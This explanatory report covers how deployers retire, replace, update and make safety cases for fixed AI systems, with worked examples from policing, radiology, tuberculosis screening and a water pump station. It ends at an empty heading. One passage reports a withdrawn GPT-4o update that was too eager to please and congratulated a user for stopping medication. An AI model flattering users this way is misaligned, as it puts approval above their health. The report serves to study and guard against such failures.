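Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, stopped using its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) rather than keep updating it. The force built HART with the University of Cambridge (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026, *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*). The tool sorted people in custody into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Those at moderate risk could join a rehabilitation programme and avoid prosecution if they completed it. Fair Trials reports in *FOI reveals over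 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* that the force assessed 12,200 people between 2016 and 2021. The force said it stopped because of the resources needed "to constantly refine and refresh the model" to meet ethical and legal requirements. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, dates the decision to September 2020, whereas Kent and colleagues give 2021.

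HART's predictions were right 53.8% of the time, while Durham's custody officers, who assessed the same people during a two-year pilot, were right 52.2% of the time. This comparison is more useful than the one made by Fair Trials, which campaigns for a ban on such tools and likens HART's accuracy to flipping a coin. HART sorted people into three categories, so random guesses would be right about a third of the time. HART did better than the officers on some measures. According to Thompson, 78.8% of its low-risk predictions were correct, compared with 66.5% of theirs. The force knew how well its fallback worked and could weigh a gain of 1.6 percentage points in overall accuracy against the cost of upkeep, but few deployers have that information when they decide whether to stop using a system.

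Durham was also better placed than most deployers to retrain its tool, having helped to build it. Retraining is difficult even then because, as Kent and colleagues point out, people whom a tool rates as high risk receive more supervision, which distorts the records just as successful treatment does in hospitals.

A tool's scores can keep affecting people after it is retired. Someone whom HART rated as high risk could not join the rehabilitation programme and may now have a conviction. Fair Trials reports that Durham has not released figures on how many people it prosecuted or diverted after an assessment. An agency that retires a system because it was inaccurate should decide which past decisions to review and keep the logs until it has done so.

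### What a usable fallback needs

A fallback needs enough staff who can still do the work, a tested way to switch over to it, and thresholds for when to do so. These are hard to arrange in a hurry, so the deployer has to plan them before it depends on the system.

Skill may fade sooner than managers expect. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI to find adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. HMP Global Learning Network reports the results for 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies performed before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of the 648 performed afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

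The study was observational, a limitation the researchers stress, according to Scimex. The effect remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences between the two periods could have contributed. The result is still a reason for deployers to remeasure their fallback periodically. Suppose an AI-assisted clinic now finds adenomas in 26% of patients. That is better than the 22.4% its doctors now achieve without AI, so switching the AI off would reduce detection until they regained their skill. Comparing the 26% with the doctors' old rate of 28.4% would make the AI look harmful.

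Regular sessions without the system can both protect and measure staff's skills. A hospital could turn the AI off for one session in 20 and compare the results. These sessions would also test the switch-over, including whether staff can find the manual forms and whether the software accepts results entered by a person. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend simulation and exercises for infrastructure operators, who can't practise on real emergencies and whose judgement suffers under stress and too much information.

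Finding enough staff to do the system's work is often the hardest part, because the deployer may have bought it to save staff time. The program that signs off 40,000 normal chest X-rays a year handles about 770 a week. With the program off, radiologists would need about 26 hours a week to read these at two minutes each. If they can spare only ten hours, they will read 300, and the backlog will grow by 470 a week to nearly 3,800 after eight weeks. Nobody will know in advance which X-rays are normal, so patients with tumours will wait in the same queue as everyone else. The hospital should decide beforehand which X-rays to read first and at what backlog it will pay another provider to help.

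Stopping an AI system can also slow care. In the London screening services, the AI's reading was usually ready within 18 minutes, while the first human reading typically took two days. A clinic that had begun offering same-day follow-up based on the AI's result would have to end it when the AI stopped.

The written limits should cover restarting the system as well as thresholds for stopping it, like those in the guidance on operational technology. A restart should require a separate test, such as a week of silent running with results inside the original acceptance limits. Otherwise, people tired from the extra work will be tempted to switch the system back on for relief.

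### Losing a model that still works

A deployer can also lose a system that is still accurate, because the developer closes, withdraws the model or has a dispute with a government. The deployer usually has some choice about how and when to respond to declining accuracy, but loses all the milder options at once when supply ends, on a date set by someone else.

When a developer fails, its customers can't count on another company buying the product, and a buyer may not want to maintain the old model. Olive AI, an American company that automated hospital paperwork, closed in October 2023. It sold its prior authorization business, which handled insurers' approval of treatment, to Humata Health, and its claims clearinghouse and patient access businesses to Waystar. Customers of those products could move to the new owners. Babylon Health, a British company known for its AI symptom checker, had failed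 two months earlier. eMed bought its British business and kept its general practice open, but its American business went into liquidation.

Even a healthy developer can withdraw a system at short notice. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. The hospital in the earlier example needed 74 days to test a replacement and train its staff. Companies that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface could keep using it, so a deployer should find out how its own product connects to the model.

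Governments can also cut off supply. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to lift certain limits on their military use. Some agencies, including the Defense Department, had six months to phase them out, while others had to stop immediately. The State Department switched its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model within days. A federal judge temporarily blocked the order in late March, but by then agencies had begun to change suppliers. The models had not become less accurate, and a promise from Anthropic to keep supplying them would not have kept them in service.

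Deployers need to prepare differently for losing a system than for drift. Escrow may help if the developer goes bankrupt, but not if the law forbids the deployer to use the model. A second supplier helps in both cases if the deployer has already tested its product. An agency that uses a language model can keep its prompts, documents and test questions in a form that works with other models, and run the questions through a competitor's model once or twice a year. It would then know roughly which tasks it could move within days and which its staff would have to do by hand while it tested the replacement properly.

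## Accepting an update from the developer

An update is often the only real repair for a fixed system whose performance has declined, but it makes the deployer's test results out of date. The sensitivity, threshold, number of alerts and results for each group apply to the old version, and the new one may differ on any of them. Checks on the data feed, such as whether laboratory results arrive in the right units, still hold if the new version uses the same inputs.

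### A better model with a different score

Tuberculosis programmes use software that scores chest X-rays, and send people with high scores for a laboratory test. Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022) ran old and new versions of two such products on 12,890 X-rays. The AUC of CAD4TB, from the Dutch company Delft Imaging, rose from 0.82 in version 6 to 0.90 in version 7. The AUC of qXR, from the Indian company Qure.ai, rose from 0.87 in version 2 to 0.91 in version 3. Both updates were improvements, but they changed what a given score meant, so a clinic couldn't simply keep its old threshold.

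Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis, and the new version tends to give lower scores.

| Version | Threshold | Cases caught | People sent for a laboratory test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 50 | 90 | 540 |
| New | 50 | 80 | 210 |
| New | 35 | 90 | 315 |

If the clinic installs the new version and leaves the threshold at 50, it misses ten more people with tuberculosis than before. It may not notice, because the laboratory's workload falls by more than half, which makes the update look like a success. At a threshold of 35, the clinic catches as many cases as before with 225 fewer tests.

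### The steps from notice to full use

1. **Get a description of the change.** The developer should say which parts it changed (weights, threshold, image processing, prompt), why, and what data it used for retraining. It should also supply its own results for both versions, including any group that did worse.
2. **Rerun the stored test set.** The deployer runs both versions on the same local cases, with the original inputs and known outcomes.
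3. **Inspect the negative flips.** These are the cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong.
4. **Run the versions side by side.** The old version stays in use while the new one scores live cases unseen.
5. **Release in stages.** One ward, clinic or pumping station goes first.
6. **Keep the old version ready.** Staff should be able to restore it, with its own threshold and settings, within an agreed time.
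7. **Retrain the staff.** They need to know which kinds of case the new version treats differently.

If the developer is updating the model because of a new scanner, the stored test set must include images from that scanner. If the developer retrained on the deployer's own records, the deployer must leave those cases out of the set. Demand forecasts are not simply right or wrong, so a utility compares the size of the old and new versions' errors day by day.

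A language model's answers vary from one run to the next. If a model answers each of 1,000 questions correctly 90% of the time, two runs of the same version will produce about 90 apparent negative flips (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), where the first answer is right and the second is wrong. The deployer should therefore run the old version twice first to learn how many flips occur without an update.

The side-by-side run takes less work than a first silent trial. When a system gives yes-or-no answers and both versions agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so reviewers need to examine only the disagreements to compare them. If the versions disagree on 90 of 1,000 cases and each review takes five minutes, the work takes 7.5 hours instead of 83. Reviewers still need to check a sample of the agreements to estimate the new version's overall accuracy.

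Neither test can catch a fault caused by staff acting on the old version's scores. *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* (2021) argues that replacing a model whose scores already prompt staff to act can make the predicted probabilities wrong. Suppose some patients have a 40% risk of deteriorating, which falls to 20% because staff respond to the old version's alerts. If the developer retrains on these records, the new version will predict 20%. With an alert threshold of 30%, it won't flag these patients, staff will no longer step in, and 40% of them will deteriorate. The stored test set comes from the same period, so 20% looks correct there, and during the side-by-side run staff are still responding to the old alerts. The fault appears only after the switch, so the hospital should watch unflagged patients closely in the first weeks.

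### From 100 errors to 70

Suppose a hospital runs the old and new versions on 1,000 stored cases, and the old version makes 100 errors and the new one 70. The new version may have corrected more than 30 errors while making new ones on cases the old version got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right | 870 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

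The update corrects 60 errors and creates 30. To judge whether the improvement could be luck, the hospital can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the 90 cases where the versions differ. If neither version were better, about 45 of these would go each way. The test statistic is:

(60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 10

A value this large would occur by chance about twice in 1,000 tests, so the new version is very probably better on cases like these. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in the error rate is about 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points.

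The hospital then has to find out who bears the 30 new errors. Suppose 200 of the patients are over 75.

| Patients | Cases | Old errors | Corrected | Created | New errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 75 | 200 | 25 | 8 | 18 | 35 |
| 75 or under | 800 | 75 | 52 | 12 | 35 |

If the new errors had fallen at random, about six would have affected the older patients, and the chance of 18 or more doing so would have been about two in a million. The error rate for these patients has risen from 12.5% to 17.5%, while the rate for everyone else has more than halved.

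It is less certain that the older patients are worse off overall. Only 26 of their cases changed, 18 for the worse and 8 for the better. By an exact version of the paired test, a split at least that uneven has a probability of about 8% if changes in either direction are equally likely. I think it would be a mistake for the hospital to install the update for everyone just because this result misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. The hospital has good evidence that this group does not share in the improvement, and it can collect more cases from older patients before deciding. In the meantime, it could use the new version for younger patients only, if the product can run both versions, or have a clinician read every case from a patient over 75.

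The types of error also matter. Suppose the 60 corrected errors were 55 false alarms and 5 missed cases, and the 30 new errors are 5 false alarms and 25 missed cases. The net effect of the update is 50 fewer false alarms and 20 more missed cases. Few doctors would call that an improvement in a system that detects bleeding in the brain.

### How often updates create new errors

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan et al., 2020) defines the negative flip rate as negative flips divided by all cases, which is 3.0% in the hospital example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides instead by the cases the old version got right, which gives 3.3%. The two rates differ much more for a system that is often wrong, so a deployer should ask which definition the developer used.

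Even an ordinary update can cause negative flips. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high rate after a model is retrained on the old data plus some new data. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that language model updates caused more negative flips when the overall gain was smaller. A modest update can therefore need as much checking as a major one.

Sheng and Lu examined five updates to small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on a set of 164 programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 that its predecessor had solved. The models had seven to nine billion parameters and no reasoning step, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

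They also tried to predict which answers would flip, but no single warning sign worked for every task and update. They sent the 10% of questions with the highest predicted risk back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, in only one of the three updates they describe in detail. Gains were limited because using the old model also loses some of the new model's correct answers. The method needs the model's internal probabilities or other internal data, which closed hosted models don't expose. For most deployers, local testing remains the practical way to find negative flips.

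### Staged release and the TruDi reports

The first stage of a rollout should be somewhere staff can spot and correct faults. A hospital might start with a daytime clinic rather than a night shift. A water company might let the new version propose pump settings for two weeks while the existing controller runs the pumps. Even 1,000 cases without a serious failure are compatible with a true failure rate of 0.3%, so later stages need monitoring too.

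Before the first stage, the deployer should rehearse returning to the old version. An update may change the format of stored records, and the old version may then be unable to read anything saved since the update. The deployer should also write down in advance what would make it go back, because a team that has spent months preparing for an update will be reluctant to withdraw it.

The TruDi Navigation System, which shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head, is an example of how hard it is to judge an update afterwards from incident reports. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the device. According to Reuters, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before that. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse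 events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of those reports allegedly involved wrong information about where instruments were.

Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection between any alleged injury and the device or its AI. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims. FDA reports may be incomplete and aren't designed to establish causes.

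The reports rose from fewer than three a year to roughly 25, but they don't include the number of operations. If surgeons used the device nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would be about the same. Publicity can also prompt people to report more. The figures are a good reason to investigate the update, but they can't show whether the AI caused harm.

A hospital can collect better evidence before it accepts such an update. It could place an instrument at known points in a plastic model of a head and measure how far each version's displayed position is from the true one. If it also records how many operations use each version, it can later compare rates between versions instead of counts.

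Some hospitals may prefer to wait before installing an update and let others find the faults. Reuters describes a study of 60 AI devices that had 182 recalls between them, 43% of which came less than a year after authorisation. Those were new products rather than updates, but faults in updates may also appear early. Waiting leaves patients at risk if the old version is already missing cases, and hospitals can't wait when the update closes a serious security hole.

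### Update opacity

Staff who use a system for months learn when to trust it. A radiologist may know, for example, that a program often mistakes old scars for tumours. An update can make that knowledge wrong without any sign on the screen. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls the underlying problem "update opacity", which occurs when experts who inspect a model can't explain why an update changed its output for a given input.

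This differs from the common complaint that AI models are black boxes. A heat map can highlight the part of an X-ray that most influenced a result, but it describes only the current version and can't show what has changed. A better test score isn't enough either, because what matters is how well the staff and the system perform together. Hatherley cites experiments in which updates disrupted people's understanding of a system, and the joint accuracy of people and AI dropped until people had relearned how the system behaved.

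Hatherley gives two reasons for holding software to a higher standard than people, who also change their minds. A doctor can ask a colleague why her advice has changed, and one model can affect far more decisions than one person. The first reason doesn't apply to medical guidelines, which change often, because nobody can question a document. But revised guidelines usually come with published reasons, which software updates often lack.

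Hatherley considers three remedies.

- **Bi-factual explanations** would tell a user why the old version gave one diagnosis to one patient and the new version gave another to a similar patient. Like other explanations produced after the fact, they would only approximate the model's reasoning, and a plausible but wrong explanation could make users overconfident.
- **Dynamic model reporting** means issuing an "update card" with each version, listing changes in accuracy, training data and known limits. The card describes the model in general and doesn't explain an individual result. It also becomes impractical if updates arrive every other day.
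- **Update compatibility** means designing updates to preserve the old version's correct answers. The compatibility score is the share of those answers that the new version also gets right, or 870 ÷ 900 = 96.7% in the hospital example.

Of these, compatibility is the easiest for a deployer to measure and put in a contract. But a developer that must preserve old answers may have to give up some improvements, and a deployer can't tell from a score of 96.7% that most of the new errors affect people over 75.

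Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity* that staff would soon ignore notices about every small change. They propose that the developer measure properties such as accuracy and stability at launch and again after each update. If the total difference from launch exceeds a set limit, the developer has to tell users. In their invented example, a model that advises whether to transfer stroke patients begins to recommend transfer more often for some elderly patients, although its overall accuracy improves slightly. Users see an on-screen warning that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, and managers and auditors get fuller records.

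The proposal has two weaknesses. The stroke update would trigger a warning only if the developer had chosen to measure transfer rates by age, because the overall figures barely moved. The rule also compares each version only with the one at launch. If the transfer rate for older patients was 20% at launch, rose to 30% with the first update and returned to 20% with the second, the second update would need no notice, even though staff had got used to 30%. Comparing each version with its predecessor as well would fix that. Ferrario and Hatherley have not tested the scheme with clinicians, and they leave the choice of measures and limits to each case.

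A hospital can immediately take the simpler step of having staff review its own list of negative flips, which shows how the system's results have changed on local patients. Staff would probably learn more from half an hour going through the 30 cases than from the developer's release notes.

### Changes agreed with the regulator in advance

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer make listed changes to a medical device without the new FDA review that a significant change would normally need. The FDA finalised its current guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

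- a description of the planned modifications
- the method for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

For example, the maker of a mammography program might plan to retrain it on images from new machines. The method would state which images the maker will use, how it will test the new version and what sensitivity that version must reach. The impact assessment would weigh the benefits against risks such as worse results on images from older machines. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device. If the maker departs from the plan, it may need a new application.

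The plan has to be specific and keep the device within its intended use. It could cover retraining for better accuracy or compatibility with another scanner, but it couldn't allow a program that helps radiologists with mammograms to become one that diagnoses lung disease. It can also allow different changes at different sites, which helps a hospital whose patients are unusual.

Under the guidance, manufacturers should state in a device's labelling that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. They should update the labelling to describe each change they make. A public summary of the authorisation should also outline the plan, so a hospital can read about it before buying the device.

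Many devices have no such plan. The first appeared in 2020, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over these plans only in December 2022, when about half of the 1,357 AI devices that Reuters counted had already been authorised.

A PCCP permits the manufacturer to update the system but doesn't oblige it to. A hospital whose system's performance has declined can't use the plan to demand a repair, and it can't make the listed changes itself. The hospital may also receive more updates than before, with no separate FDA review of each one. That makes local testing more important, and the hospital should ask whether updates install automatically.

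Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act works similarly for high-risk systems. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

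A fixed system doesn't continue to learn, so this exception doesn't obviously apply to it. But a substantial modification is by definition an unplanned change, so a provider could argue that no new assessment is needed for retraining it planned and documented. The FDA reviews every PCCP itself. Under the Act, many providers of stand-alone systems assess their own compliance, while an outside body usually checks AI in medical devices. Here too, the provider decides whether to plan changes, and the deployer has no right to require a plan.

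### When another company changes the model underneath

A product built on a foundation model can change even when its own developer has done nothing. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put extra formatting marks around the code.

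Critics replied that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of ability, and that the June code was often fine once someone removed the marks around it. The distinction matters little to a deployer whose software expects bare code, because that software will fail either way. OpenAI had announced both versions and let customers stay on the older one for a time. The change affected products that asked for "GPT-4" without naming a version.

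In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too eager to please. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI site, reports that the model congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking medication. The article also classifies 143 updates that five large developers announced between October 2023 and January 2025. It finds that 61.1% could increase what the EU calls systemic risk and that 4.8% focused on safety and security. The first category is broad and includes new features and wider distribution, such as the release of an iPhone app. Lists of announced updates also omit changes that developers make without saying so, and there is little good evidence on how often that happens.

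A deployer can watch for such changes by regularly asking the system a fixed set of questions. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, describes the firm's 2024 proposal to repeat a performance test every night in case a cloud supplier had changed the model. Counting changed answers is more sensitive than tracking accuracy. Suppose 12 of 200 answers normally differ in substance from the previous night's. If 50 differ one night, something has probably changed, even if the number of correct answers is the same. The cause may be the prompt or the document store, so the deployer should check those before concluding that the foundation model has changed.

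### The FDA's questions about foundation models

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In it, the FDA asks 26 questions, with answers due by 19 October 2026, including how a device manufacturer should detect and evaluate changes that another company makes to the underlying model. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it proposes no change in policy.

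Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes an approach under discussion in which the manufacturer would test the finished product before sale and repeat the tests after a change to the model, prompts, document search or safety filters. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) might cover some of these changes, but the FDA recognises that manufacturers may struggle to specify them in advance. Even a manufacturer that can plan its own retraining would find it hard to describe a future version of a model that another company is developing.

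The paper also suggests voluntary "master files", in which the developer of a foundation model would give the FDA confidential information about the model's design, training data and known failures, along with commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, device manufacturers could refer to the file in their own applications, but they would still have to show that the finished device is safe. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026), compares this to a gel capsule maker, who can tell the FDA what is in the capsule without telling the drug company.

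The file would inform the regulator, but the hospital and even the device manufacturer might never see it. A developer could also decline to submit one, and the FDA refers to a "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics suggests that a file could help a developer win business from device makers, which seems plausible for companies that want medical customers. Others may decide that medicine is too small a market to justify the effort.

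Innolitics strongly favours having the FDA accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, arguing that a study before launch measures only one version. The firm sells services to companies that would benefit from this change. Lenz (2026) is more doubtful in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on a blog about FDA law. She writes that the FDA has offered this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it in practice, and that the monitoring rules may need new legal powers. She also points out that the paper doesn't explain how a manufacturer should specify what a device with such varied outputs is meant to do, which the manufacturer must settle before setting a pass mark.

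The exchange would shift some risk to hospitals, because they would be using products with less evidence behind them. It could still be fair if manufacturers had to share the monitoring results and stop a product that failed.

Binding rules are probably a long way off. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, and notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and key guidance years later. Hall Render advises companies to check now whether their contracts cover model versions, notice of updates, audits and incident response. A hospital can ask the product's developer to show that its contract with the foundation model company includes these terms.

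## Setting out the safety case and deciding when it expires

Local tests, contract terms and monitoring each supply part of the evidence that a fixed system is safe. An assurance case combines this evidence into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A deployer that writes one has to name everything it relies on, and can then work out which changes should make it stop using the system.

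### The parts of a case

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers build safety cases for critical systems. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment. The argument links claims to evidence in steps. Each step supports a larger claim with smaller ones, until evidence directly supports the smallest claims.

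The argument also depends on assumptions, for example that next year's demand will resemble last year's. A doubt that would break one of the argument's steps is called a defeater. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), the team must refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk before the case is finished. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in this work, so they ask how much each piece of evidence adds to belief in the claim and whether it would fit the opposite claim just as well.

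### A case for a pump station

Suppose a water utility pumps water up to a tank that supplies 40,000 people. The tank is 5 metres deep, and each metre holds 1,000 cubic metres. The town uses about 10,000 cubic metres a day and up to 700 in the busiest hour. Two pumps deliver 400 cubic metres an hour each. The utility has bought a fixed model that decides every half-hour which pumps to run, so that the tank fills when electricity is cheap.

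The model can only send requests to a conventional controller to start or stop a pump. *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), calls this kind of arrangement a bounded deployment because it limits the system's authority, connections and the harm it can do.

**The claim.** From 1 April 2027 to 31 March 2028, schedules from version 3.2 of the model will take the tank level below 1 metre no more often than once in 50 years, and the mains pressure above 7 bar no more often than once in 50 years.

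The **operating range** covers days when demand is between 7,000 and 12,000 cubic metres, both pumps work, and no main has burst. Outside this range, the controller returns to a fixed timetable.

Four limits operate independently of the model and override its outputs. A float switch starts both pumps when the tank falls to 2 metres, and another stops them at 4.7 metres. A pressure switch stops them at 7 bar and overrides the float switches. A timer prevents either pump from restarting within 15 minutes, because rapid starts and stops send pressure waves through the pipes.

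Anyone can check the low-level limit without knowing how the model works. When the town is using water at its peak rate of 700 cubic metres an hour and no pump is running, the tank's level would take about 86 minutes to fall from 2 metres to 1. The two pumps together deliver 800 cubic metres an hour, so running both would raise the level even at peak demand.

### Evidence held and evidence taken on trust

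*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for AI agents in banks. It labels each entry as measured, checked against the running configuration, taken from a document, attested by a named owner, or absent. The utility can label its evidence in much the same way.

| Evidence | Label |
| --- | --- |
| A 90-day silent trial, November to January, in which no schedule would have taken the tank below 2 metres | Measured |
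| A replay of 60 hot days from past summers in a simulation of the network | Measured, in simulation |
| Monthly tests that force each switch to act | Measured |
| Controller settings that stop the model from changing the limits | Configuration |
| The developer's report of results at other utilities | Document |
| The developer's statement that the training data included droughts | Attested |
| The training data | Absent |

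The winter trial is weak evidence that the model is sound, because winter demand is easy to meet. Suppose a sound model would pass the trial 99% of the time and an unsound one 90%. A reviewer who starts out 50% confident that the model is sound should be only 52% confident after a pass. If a sound model would also pass the summer replay 99% of the time, but an unsound one only 20%, a pass there would instead raise the reviewer's confidence to 83%. The replay's value still depends on how well the simulation matches the real pipes.

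### Doubts and assumptions that age

An engineer might object that the tank's level gauge could stick, and then neither the model nor the controller would detect that the tank was emptying. The float switches address this objection because they don't use the gauge.

A harder doubt to answer is that the model may let the tank run low just before electricity becomes cheap, to save money. If the power fails with the tank at 2.2 metres, the town has about 1.7 hours at peak demand before the level reaches 1 metre, compared with 4.3 hours from 4 metres. The limits don't prevent this, because 2.2 metres is within them. The utility accepts the remaining risk because a contractor can bring a generator within an hour.

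That answer lasts only as long as the contract. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why a team raised or dismissed each doubt, and what assumption it relied on, so that reviewers can reopen the doubt when circumstances change. For every assumption, the utility records an event that would void it and a date by which someone must renew it.

| Assumption | Event that voids it | Renew by |
| --- | --- | --- |
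| The model is the version tested | Any change to its weights, inputs or settings | 31 March 2028 |
| Two pumps can meet peak demand | An hour above 750 cubic metres, or a pump delivering less than 380 | 1 October 2027 |
| The model seldom needs the low-level switch | More than five low-level starts in a quarter | End of each quarter |
| The switches work | A failed test or any rewiring | 30 days after the last test |
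| Electricity is cheap at the hours tested | A new tariff | 30 September 2027 |
| A generator can arrive within an hour | A slow drill or a cancelled contract | 31 December 2027 |
| Staff can run the pumps by hand | A shift without a trained operator | Six months after the last drill |
| The developer passes on faults found elsewhere | A fault notice, or no reply to a request | End of each quarter |

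Hsu and colleagues' profiles can end in the same two ways, because each has a validity interval and a machine-readable list of invalidating events. Their example profile, for a coding agent, is valid for one month or until a material change to the model, its tools or its controls, whichever comes first. A new area of use, a more consequential type of action or the removal of a critical control would also ordinarily void a profile. Some changes call only for a partial retest. At the pump station, a new tariff would mean rerunning the simulation but not retesting the switches.

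Their profile also sets the overall level of assurance at the level of its weakest part. If the same rule applies to dates, the pump case expires as soon as any one of its dates passes without renewal. If staff last tested the switches on 1 April and then forget the next test, the case ends on 1 May, eleven months before its final date.

When the case lapses, the controller returns to the station's fallback, the fixed timetable. If pumping uses 4,000 kilowatt-hours a day at 20 pence each, and the model saves 8%, each day without it costs £64. The utility can therefore afford to apply the dates strictly. A hospital could lose warnings that patients need if the case for its sepsis alert lapses, so it should start renewing the case well before the deadline.

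Hsu and colleagues' proposal is a working draft, and they say the next step is to compile profiles for real deployments. They also acknowledge that a system can change between observations. Listing an invalidating event in the safety case protects the utility only if a person or software is monitoring for it.

### Guards or confidence in the model

Testing the model would not be enough to support the utility's safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system runs for some period without failing, and nothing else is known about it, its chance of getting through another period of the same length is only about 50%. If the 90-day trial passed without a failure, the model would have about an even chance of running another 90 days without one. By the same reasoning, its chance of a full year without failure would be about 20%.

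Engineers normally add to the confidence they get from testing by examining the design. If they are 95% sure that it contains no faults, they can expect the system to run without failure for about ten times as long as the tests alone would suggest. Each year without a failure then gives them more reason to expect another, provided the future resembles the past. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can reach such confidence in a learned model, because its workings are opaque. They would trust the model as little as possible and put simpler, well-understood guards around it. They note that engineers developed very similar methods for off-the-shelf software and for software of uncertain origin. A utility that buys a sealed model is in much the same position as the users of such software.

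Their report contrasts this with an approach that bases confidence on the model itself, through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. It describes a spectrum between the two. The pump station shows why a deployer can't ignore the model's quality. Suppose the low-level switch fails once in 100 demands, and operators then miss one alarm in ten. If these failures are independent, the tank falls below 1 metre once in 1,000 demands. A model that needs the switch 20 times a year just meets the target of once in 50 years. A model that needs it every day would breach the limit about once every 2.7 years.

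This is why the case allows no more than five low-level starts in a quarter. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a measure a safety performance indicator, and it gives warning while the guard is still preventing harm. The calculation may underestimate the risk, though, because a flood in the control room could disable the switch and the alarm together. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that no feasible test can establish that failures are independent.

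Guards also work only against hazards that someone has identified. A schedule could keep the level and pressure within limits but leave water in the tank so long that its chlorine decays, and none of the switches would react. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures of modern aircraft to mistakes in working out what safety required, and none to software that failed to meet its verified specification. The utility has to look for hazards it has missed before it can rely on its switches, and here it should also limit how long water stays in the tank.

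Nuclear plants combine the two approaches in layers. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system stops it if it leaves those bounds. Engineers assure the shutdown system most strongly, and the limitation system makes shutdowns rarer. At the pump station, the model is the control system, the float switches are the limitation system, and the pressure switch is the shutdown system.

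The argument for guards is weaker when the guard itself needs AI to perceive the scene. A float switch detects low water directly, but a self-driving car's guard has to know where the pedestrians are. If it relies on the car's own perception system, it will miss any pedestrian that system misses. Before an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, its sensors had detected her for more than five seconds, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown, and never worked out her path. A separate perception system could help, but it would also be hard to assure. Simple emergency braking avoids the problem, but it covers only some kinds of collision and can stop the car abruptly for no good reason.

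The utility would face this limit if it bought a camera system to stop the pumps whenever a person was in the water near the river intake. A second camera system might fail in the same fog. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest changing the task so that a simple guard is enough, for example by giving a driverless bus its own track. The utility could fence off the intake and fit a switch that stops the pumps when the gate opens. A hospital can't do this with chest X-rays, because no gauge shows whether an image contains a tumour. Its safety case has to rely much more on measured accuracy and on people checking the results.

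For pump scheduling, guards are clearly the better basis for the safety claim. The utility needs only enough confidence in the model to expect that it won't trigger them too often.

### Frozen at approval or updated on a plan

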